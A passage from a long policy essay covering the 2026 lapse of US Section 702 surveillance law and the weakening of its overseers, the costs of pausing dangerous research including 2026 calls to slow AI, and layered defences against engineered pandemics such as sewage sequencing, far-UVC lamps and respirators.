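The authority to collect telephone records lapsed in March 2020, when the House and Senate failed to agree on a renewal. The NSA had already given up the narrower programme that replaced bulk collection, so the expiry mostly removed a power the agency no longer wanted. Investigations already under way could continue under the old rules.

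Agencies could also avoid limits on what they may demand from companies by buying similar information from data brokers, a gap in the law that Amodei later warned about. In January 2024 Wyden released a letter in which the NSA acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet use. Don Bell of the Project on Government Oversight, quoted in Mother Jones, compares this to a police officer paying a landlord to get into somebody's flat.

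### Section 702 and the FBI's searches

Agencies collect messages under Section 702 through American telephone and internet companies. Each year the court approves categories of intelligence and rules for handling it, but the agencies choose individual targets themselves. They had about 89,000 targets in 2013 and 292,000 in 2024. Messages that Americans send to a target end up in the database too, and the FBI can then search for those Americans without a warrant. Americans' protection therefore depends almost entirely on the rules for access to the database.

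FBI staff broke those rules repeatedly. In an opinion that the government released in 2023, the court described a search for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, only eight of whom had enough connection to foreign influence to justify the search. Staff had also searched for 133 people arrested during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. In another case, they searched for a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a police chief.

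The government publishes yearly counts of the FBI's searches for Americans' data. Each figure covers the twelve months to the end of November.

| Year | Searches |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |

The 2021 figure is unusually high because the FBI ran about 1.9 million search terms while looking for possible victims of foreign hackers, but no single case explains the 95 per cent fall between 2022 and 2024. In 2021 the FBI changed its software so that a search no longer included Section 702 data unless the user asked for it, and began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. In April 2024 Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve nearly every search for an American, and banned most searches that looked only for evidence of an ordinary crime. Much of the fall came before this law, so the change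 to the software's default setting may have reduced searches more than the law did.

Fewer searches do not necessarily mean fewer violations, and the counts are incomplete. In October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general described a tool with filters that had let FBI staff find particular people's messages without the system recording a search. Overseers who rely on an agency's own counts will miss searches like these.

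Privacy groups most wanted a warrant requirement for these searches, but it failed in the House in April 2024 on a 212–212 tie. Officials argued that getting warrants would take too long and that they can rarely show probable cause at the start of an investigation. A search may also protect the American it targets, as in the hacking case. These are good reasons for exceptions in emergencies and for victims, but they hardly justify searching for information about campaign donors.

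The power has meanwhile spread to new purposes. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center complains that a temporary counterterrorism power is now also used in drug and cybersecurity investigations. Congress openly approved one instance of this function creep in 2024, when it added international drug trafficking to the law's definition of foreign intelligence. Surveillance of drug gangs and hackers may be justified, but each added purpose makes it harder to argue that the power exists only to prevent catastrophe.

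### What happened when the law expired

Short extensions moved the 2024 law's expiry date from 20 April 2026 to 12 June. The House passed a renewal until 2029 that would have required FBI lawyers, but not judges, to approve searches for information about Americans. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up. Many Democrats had withdrawn their support after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, to temporarily run the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Shutt reports in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* that Congress missed the deadline for the first time in nearly two decades.

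The surveillance continued after the law expired because an earlier Congress had let the agencies keep collecting until the court's latest annual approval runs out in March 2027, nine months after the expiry date. In November Jay Clayton, by then Director of National Intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of messages collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted a prompt renewal, because companies might start refusing to cooperate.

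It did give reformers leverage. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, and Jim Himes, who will chair the House Intelligence Committee, expects that a renewal next year would be "very different", but he would rather renew the law before the new members arrive. Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* points out that adding the renewal to the annual defence bill would remove this leverage, because legislators would not get a separate vote on warrants. More than two dozen groups asked congressional leaders not to do this. They also warned that AI is making it cheaper to analyse Americans' data at scale, in a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*. The outcome was still open on 20 November, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew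 Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

Congress may also have to vote before the public knows how the court now interprets the power. Macon (2026), in *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA*, reports that a ruling the court issued in March was still secret in mid-November, two months after the legal deadline for declassifying it. Two senators said the ruling concerned how analysts can read Americans' messages without a warrant. The 2015 rule on publishing important rulings was supposed to prevent this kind of secrecy.

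### An executive that fired its overseers

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which found little benefit from the telephone records, also reviewed Section 702. In September 2023 it found the programme valuable, but a three-to-two majority wanted a court to approve the FBI's access to Americans' messages. Grayer (2026), in *FISA*, notes that the Board's public report also mentioned a "highly sensitive technique" first authorized in 2022. Outsiders would probably not have learned this from the agencies' ordinary announcements.

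In January 2025 the Trump administration fired the Board's three Democratic members, one of whom had only days left in her term. The Board needs three members for a quorum and had only one left, so it could no longer open investigations or issue official reports. Two of the dismissed members sued, and in May a federal judge ruled that firing them had been unlawful because it defeated the purpose of an independent overseer. An appeals court suspended the ruling that summer while the case continued.

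The administration had an arguable legal case, because the law that made the Board independent does not explicitly require a president to have a reason for dismissing its members. The dismissals also fitted a wider pattern. Trump fired about 17 inspectors general in the same month, and in May 2025 the FBI closed its own office for auditing surveillance searches. The firings and the closure left fewer people able to check whether officials were following the rules on Section 702, but did not change the rules themselves.

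The Board had been weak long before Trump's second term. It had no members from early 2008 until 2012, and no quorum for much of 2017 and 2018. It can publish findings and recommend changes, but it cannot order an agency to do anything. A stronger design would keep members in office until the Senate confirmed their successors and let a president remove them only for misconduct. But the Supreme Court has been widening presidents' power to dismiss officials, so the limit on removal might not survive. An inspectorate that belonged to Congress, as the Government Accountability Office does, would be harder for a president to disable, though a Congress friendly to the president could still withhold its funding or refuse to publish its reports.

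### The European approach to bulk interception

The European Court of Human Rights considered similar powers in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a case campaigners brought after Snowden's disclosures. In May 2021 its Grand Chamber held that bulk interception does not in itself violate the right to private life, but that states need "end-to-end safeguards". An independent body must approve the operation at the start, officials must assess at each stage, from collection to use, whether the intrusion is necessary and proportionate, and someone independent must supervise the officials and review the operation afterwards.

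Britain's old system failed this test for three reasons. A government minister, not an independent body, approved the warrants. Applications did not describe the categories of search terms that analysts would use, and analysts could use search terms linked to a particular person without prior approval. Section 702 has a similar gap, since the American court does not approve individual targets.

The European court in Strasbourg was much more willing than the US Supreme Court to hear the complaint. It sometimes lets people complain about secret surveillance without proving that it affected them. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 by five votes to four because the lawyers and journalists who had sued could not prove that anyone had watched them, which was hard to do because the surveillance was secret.

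But the ruling came almost eight years after the disclosures, and Britain had already replaced the law in question with a 2016 law that requires a judicial commissioner to approve a minister's warrant. One judge, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, dissented in part and warned that the court had opened the gates to an electronic "Big Brother" in Europe. His worry was reasonable, since governments can now cite the judgment as permission for bulk interception as long as they follow the right procedures.

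The old British law also shows function creep on a small scale. In 2008 Poole council, in southern England, used its powers to follow a family for about three weeks because officials suspected the parents of lying about living in a school's catchment area. A tribunal ruled this unlawful in 2010, and parliament later required councils to get a magistrate's approval for such surveillance. The abuse was corrected fairly quickly in this case because the council told the family what it had done.

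### How late is too late?

People who trust democracies to correct themselves have a good deal of evidence. Congress stopped the agencies from collecting everyone's telephone records, and the FBI now makes far fewer searches for Americans than it did in 2021. Mother Jones reports that in November's elections, cities across the country voted to remove Flock number-plate cameras or to prevent their installation without public approval. Above all, the United States has had very powerful surveillance agencies for eighty years and has kept changing its government through elections. This is strong evidence against the idea that large-scale surveillance must soon produce a dictatorship.

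The sceptics have the better argument about timing. The secret collection of telegrams lasted about 30 years before the public learned of it, and COINTELPRO lasted 15. The NSA collected telephone records in bulk for 12 years before Snowden's disclosures, at first without a court order, although a newspaper reported part of the story in 2006. In the biggest cases, burglars, journalists' sources and a contractor who now faces criminal charges exposed the surveillance after the official overseers had failed to do so. Some members of the intelligence committees knew about the telephone programme but could not legally tell the public. Reform usually ended a particular practice but left the agencies able to do something similar. Section 702 now covers more than three times as many targets as it did in 2013.

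Whether late correction is good enough depends on the worst thing officials could do in the meantime. A society can survive ten years of unjustified searches, although some people will suffer badly. It may not survive ten years in which a government uses the same system to watch judges, journalists and rival candidates, because they are the people who would have to correct the abuse. A law can reasonably permit a surveillance system if these people could still act when it was misused. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would not meet this condition, because whoever controlled it could find a journalist's source within minutes.

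AI could also slow the correction of abuses. Every American disclosure depended on an insider or on paper files that a burglar could carry away. If software did most of the analysts' work, far fewer people would know about an illegal programme and be able to report it. Bullock and his co-authors note that human officials bring motives and loyalties to their work that AI agents may not reliably share. A surveillance law for automated agencies would therefore need to give outside inspectors direct access to the systems, because lawmakers could no longer rely on a troubled employee to tell a newspaper.

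## Slowing dangerous technology or defending against it

Laws can restrain the people who run a surveillance system, but a country that faced less of a threat from attackers would need less surveillance. Governments can reduce that threat by delaying a dangerous technology or by building defences that make attacks fail. The two policies work best together, because a delay does little good unless people use the time to prepare.

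### Do stagnant societies collapse?

Slowing down offers a way out of the dilemma only if Suleyman and Bhaskar are wrong that technologically stagnant societies tend to collapse. History supports their claim less than it seems to. Almost every society before about 1800 was technologically stagnant by modern standards, so almost all the collapses and long periods of stability before then occurred in stagnant societies. To show that stagnation causes collapse, a historian would have to compare stagnant societies with more inventive ones of the same era. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer and colleagues studied how long more than 300 premodern states lasted. A state's risk of ending rose over its first two centuries and then levelled off. This suggests that states become more vulnerable with age, but the study did not measure how inventive they were.

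Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns doesn't fit the claim well. From the 1630s the shoguns kept out most foreigners, and the country had more than two centuries of internal peace. Its isolation ended after American warships arrived in 1853. A country that stops developing technology while its rivals continue may therefore end up at their mercy, which is a good reason for countries to slow down together.

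Suleyman and Bhaskar also argue, more convincingly, that stagnant societies lose the ability to solve problems. A world that gave up research for ever could not develop a treatment for a new disease. But a society can delay one technology by a few years without giving up research for ever. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. After a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975, most of the work resumed under safety rules, and a large biotechnology industry grew out of it.

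### The price of a year without science

A short halt to all research would still have significant drawbacks. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, compares the world as it is with one in which all science stops for a year. The pause delays by a year what he calls the time of perils, when small groups can engineer deadly viruses, but it also leaves later generations slightly poorer and less healthy.

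He introduces the argument with a parent whose child will be born just as the time of perils begins. If science continues, the child spends one extra year exposed to an additional chance d of dying. An early death would also mean that the grandchild was never born, so two lifetimes are at stake, each worth U. The grandchild gains from the extra year of science, by a proportion x through higher income and y through longer life. The gains and losses balance when

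2dU = (x + y)U, so d = (x + y) / 2

Clancy puts x at 0.125 per cent and y at 0.261 per cent, which makes the break-even risk about 0.19 per cent a year.

His full model covers the world's population. He assumes that the time of perils starts in 15 years, and that a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology and another 54 to reach the average person. An engineered virus would spread in weeks, so the harm can arrive long before the benefits. He also assumes a 2 per cent chance each year that something like transformative AI changes the world so much that past trends no longer help with forecasting, which reduces the weight of distant benefits. The break-even risk falls to between 0.13 and 0.15 per cent a year, depending on how he models health. That would mean 10 to 12 million deaths every year, roughly the toll of COVID-19 in 2021.

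Clancy estimated the danger using a forecasting tournament in which up to 89 superforecasters (people with strong records of forecasting short-term questions) debated with 14 biosecurity experts.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added yearly risk of death during the time of perils | 0.0021 per cent | 0.0385 per cent |
| Yearly risk of human extinction from an engineered virus | 0.00016 per cent | 0.0229 per cent |
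| How much the long-run future must be worth for a pause to pay, in years of the whole world's present welfare | 19,000 to 91,000 | 95 to 472 |

Both forecasts of deaths are far below the break-even level, so a general pause does more harm than good if extinction is impossible. But extinction would also destroy everything later generations might have had. Anyone who accepts the experts' forecast and expects humanity to prosper for another thousand years should therefore want the pause. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' forecast should want it only if they put an enormous value on the distant future.

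The result therefore depends mainly on the probability of extinction, and the two groups' estimates of it differ by a factor of more than 140. Clancy trusts the superforecasters more because participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. Those most worried about AI also gave much higher odds of disaster from asteroids and volcanoes, which suggests general pessimism. These reasons are fair but indirect, since nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, and 14 experts is a small group.

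A pause would also achieve nothing if the dangerous discoveries had already been published and AI only had to make them usable. Taking this into account, Clancy thinks there is about a 6 per cent chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk. He admits that the losses in that case could be large enough to outweigh the gains in all other cases.

### Delaying only the dangerous part

Clancy's calculation is about science as a whole. He leaves out AI development, because companies do most of it outside the academic system he is studying. A delay to selected work would cost far less. Suppose that stopping a share f of all science is enough to postpone the time of perils by a year, and that it costs the same share of the benefits. The parent's break-even risk becomes

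d = f(x + y) / 2

If f is 1 per cent, this comes to about 0.0019 per cent a year. The superforecasters' estimate is slightly higher than that, and the experts' is 20 times as high, so this pause would be worthwhile on either forecast, even with no risk of extinction. The 1 per cent figure is invented, but the calculation shows why an argument against stopping science has little bearing on whether to stop a few experiments.

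It requires someone to identify the dangerous part. Von Neumann doubted that anyone could do this for more than about five years. Clancy replies that several years could be quite valuable now if AI is about to transform what people can do.

Mirror life research is close to an ideal case for slowing a dangerous technology. Mirror bacteria would be made of molecules that are mirror images of those in ordinary organisms, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. Nobody has made such bacteria, and in December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards mirror cells, argued in the journal Science against doing so. The work is difficult, few laboratories do it, and society would lose little without it. Dangerous uses of AI are much harder to separate from beneficial ones, because the same model can help a doctor, an accountant and an attacker.

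### The 2026 calls to slow AI

In 2026, leaders of AI companies asked for a slowdown. Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that the calls followed the resignation of one of Anthropic's leading researchers.

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) adds that smaller experiments continue, so only some work is delayed. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and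 security, and is moving more than 100 other employees.

Amodei also wants a legal limit on how fast AI can help build better AI. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on later models, except for safety research. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an account hostile to the plan. The wait would give people time to study each model before it influenced the next.

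OpenAI's leaders answered within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI may surpass people. Earlier in November, the company had suggested using perplexity to measure the pace of progress, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Perplexity shows how badly a model predicts text after pre-training, so a rapid fall would indicate rapid progress. But a company can also make a model more capable after pre-training, and perplexity would not measure that improvement.

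Opponents distrust both the plan and the motives behind it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei says much about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large companies to shape the rules to keep out smaller ones. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suspects that spending billions on a race has simply become a poor sales pitch. China has called the proposals a "Cold War tactic". In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

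Anthropic has interests on both sides. It raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before the second essay, so it has investors who want growth, but it could also benefit from rules that burden its rivals. Neither fact makes Amodei wrong about the danger. If, as he says, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, the delay is a real sacrifice, but it does little to postpone dangerous capabilities unless rivals join in. Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November. The more certain benefit of the delay is that Anthropic's next model will be harder to steal.

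### Using the time to build defences

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to speed up some technologies instead of slowing everything down. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) he proposed "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration (the d can also stand for decentralised). Investors and governments would favour inventions that help defenders more than attackers, such as secure software, better air filters and local energy supplies. Much of their appeal is that they protect everyone without an authority having to decide who is dangerous. But in a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin also suggested preparing the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency.

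Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2025 that defenders usually get some warning before a new AI capability spreads. The first company to reach the capability spends heavily on it, and others can reproduce it cheaply only later. She calls this interval an adaptation buffer and says governments should use it to prepare, because they cannot prevent the capability's spread indefinitely.

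Her idea helps show which delays are useful. If every company trains its next model six weeks later, the buffer starts later but lasts just as long. The buffer grows if a company builds the model on time and keeps it from everyone but defenders for six more weeks. Early access for defenders works well for software, because engineers can often repair a flaw within days of finding it. Replacing the ventilation in a country's schools takes years, far longer than open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, so work on physical defences has to start long before the dangerous capability appears.

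The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think that one leak or one uncooperative country can defeat restrictions on access to AI, and that such restrictions concentrate power in the few organisations that keep access. They prefer resilience, which means putting defences where attacks do harm. For example, email filters and browsers can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it. This argument is convincing for fraud and many cyberattacks, which victims survive and learn from, but less so for a pandemic, because the first failure could kill millions of people before anyone could learn from it.

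### Stopping a virus without knowing who released it

The biologist Kevin Esvelt applied similar thinking to pandemics in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022). To delay an attack, he would ban experiments that identify which viruses could cause a pandemic, make laboratories insure against catastrophes, and screen all synthetic DNA. Sequencing would detect a new outbreak early, and protective equipment and clean air would protect essential workers from infection so that they could keep society running while others stayed at home.

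Researchers in San Diego led by Smruthi Karthikeyan reported in 2022 that they had detected new COVID-19 variants in wastewater up to 14 days before tests on patients did. If infections double every three days, a 14-day warning comes when about one twenty-fifth as many people are infected as when patient tests would find the variant. But the researchers knew which virus they were looking for. To find an unknown one, a laboratory has to sequence all the genetic material in the sample, and hardly any of it will come from the new germ. If one fragment in ten million does, a laboratory that reads a billion fragments will find about 100 from the germ. If sequencing each sample this way costs $1,000, daily samples from 50 cities would cost about $18 million a year, plus staff.

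Sewage monitoring can track disease in a population without identifying anyone. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London sewage, and the health service offered extra vaccinations to all the city's children aged one to nine without needing to know who had shed the virus. This privacy depends on sampling far from people's homes. In August 2020 the University of Arizona found coronavirus in the sewage of one dormitory, tested its 311 residents and identified two infected students. Sewage also contains traces of illegal drugs, and sequencing it can pick up human DNA, so a law should limit how close to a building officials may sample and require laboratories to delete human sequences.

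Clean air works against germs that nobody has identified. Far-UVC lamps produce a short-wavelength ultraviolet light that kills microbes but hardly penetrates skin. Ewan Eadie and colleagues (2022) tested five of them in a room-sized chamber that already had three air changes an hour. The lamps removed as many airborne bacteria as another 184 air changes would have. The share of bacteria left was therefore

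3 / (3 + 184) = 1.6 per cent

Results in ordinary buildings are likely to be worse, because people also infect each other at close range and in rooms without lamps. In 2025, Andrew Shoubridge and colleagues published a randomized trial of germicidal ultraviolet lamps in four Australian care homes, where the lamps were installed only in shared areas. The homes had about 9 per cent fewer respiratory infections while the lamps were on, but the difference could have been due to chance. Researchers do not yet know how much infection the lamps can prevent across whole buildings.

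Respirators are cheaper and better understood. American workplace rules assume that a well-fitted reusable half-mask cuts the airborne contaminants its wearer inhales by 90 per cent. At about $30 each, masks for 55 million American essential workers would cost $1.65 billion, excluding spare filters. They can be stored for years, but they protect nobody if they are stored in the wrong place or people refuse to wear them.

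Vaccines come last. Britain authorised the first thoroughly tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut this to 100 days. One modelling study estimated that meeting that target, with better manufacturing, could have prevented about 8.3 million more deaths by the end of 2021. But 100 days is a long time in a fast epidemic. A thousand infections that doubled every three days would, in theory, exceed the world's population by day 69. If masks and clean air lengthened the doubling time to ten days, infections would total about a million by day 100, and most people could still benefit from the vaccine.

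None of these defences has to be perfect. If each infected person would infect three others, and three independent measures each prevent a third of infections, the average falls to

3 × (2/3)³ = 0.89

Each case then leads to less than one new case on average, and the outbreak dies out. The measures would also reduce ordinary influenza, so a country would benefit from them even if nobody attacked it.

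### Weapons that are easier to make than to stop

Barnett and Scher doubt that this approach can succeed everywhere. They expect some weapons, particularly biological ones, to be much easier to make than to stop. Defenders would have to succeed in every important field and stay ahead while AI helped attackers invent new weapons. Threats of retaliation would not stop a suicidal terrorist. Barnett and Scher consider relying on defence reckless under these conditions, though they concede that it may prevent some disasters.

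Nielsen calls the worst possibility a "dominant" recipe for ruin, one that would be extremely hard to defend against whatever other defences people had built. An easy way to make a black hole on the earth's surface would be an example, though he considers it implausible. He worries more about self-replicating machines or organisms that consume everything around them. He also notes that researchers accidentally made mousepox far more lethal, and that others later made it far more lethal even to vaccinated mice. A society that relied on vaccines alone would be badly exposed to a human virus of that kind. The only protection against a dominant recipe may be to avoid the research that leads to it, as the scientists proposed for mirror life.

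Barnett and Scher are probably right that defence will not be enough in some fields. Partial defence still helps, because it increases the number of attackers or attempts needed to cause a catastrophe. On Bostrom's assumptions, multiplying that number by ten helps as much as removing nine out of ten attackers.

More attempts also give the police more chances. Suppose an attacker would succeed at the first try without any defences, but defences make each attempt fail nine times in ten. If nobody investigates the failures, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. If police catch the attacker after 30 per cent of failed attempts, the chance P of eventual success satisfies

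P = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 × P

which gives P = 0.27. The defences and the police each have an unimpressive record, but together they stop nearly three attackers in four. The police also start from a failed attack, so they can investigate its traces and do not need to monitor everyone in advance.

### When controls could relax

If a person with a contagious disease would normally infect R others, defences must prevent more than 1 − 1/R of infections to stop an outbreak. That means more than two thirds of infections for a disease as contagious as early COVID-19, for which R was about 3, and more than 93 per cent for one closer to measles, with an R of 15. No country is close to reaching the higher figure without closing schools and workplaces, but one that could would have much less need to know who was growing viruses.

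The defences would also have to be in place before a government relaxed its controls. A lamp still in the laboratory does not protect the public, and a stockpile in one rich country does not protect people elsewhere if the germ can reach them. Testers should try to defeat the defences as an informed attacker would, because an engineered germ might break down in sewage too quickly to be detected, or spread by touch instead of through the air. At least two of the defences should work in different ways, so that one unexpected trait in a germ does not defeat them all.

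Governments should demand stronger evidence that defences work when a decision is hard to reverse. A government that eases a licence rule for laboratory equipment for a year can tighten it again if the defences prove inadequate. But once an open-weight model or an article explaining how to make a virus more deadly is published, the government cannot recall it, so the defences against it should be working before publication.
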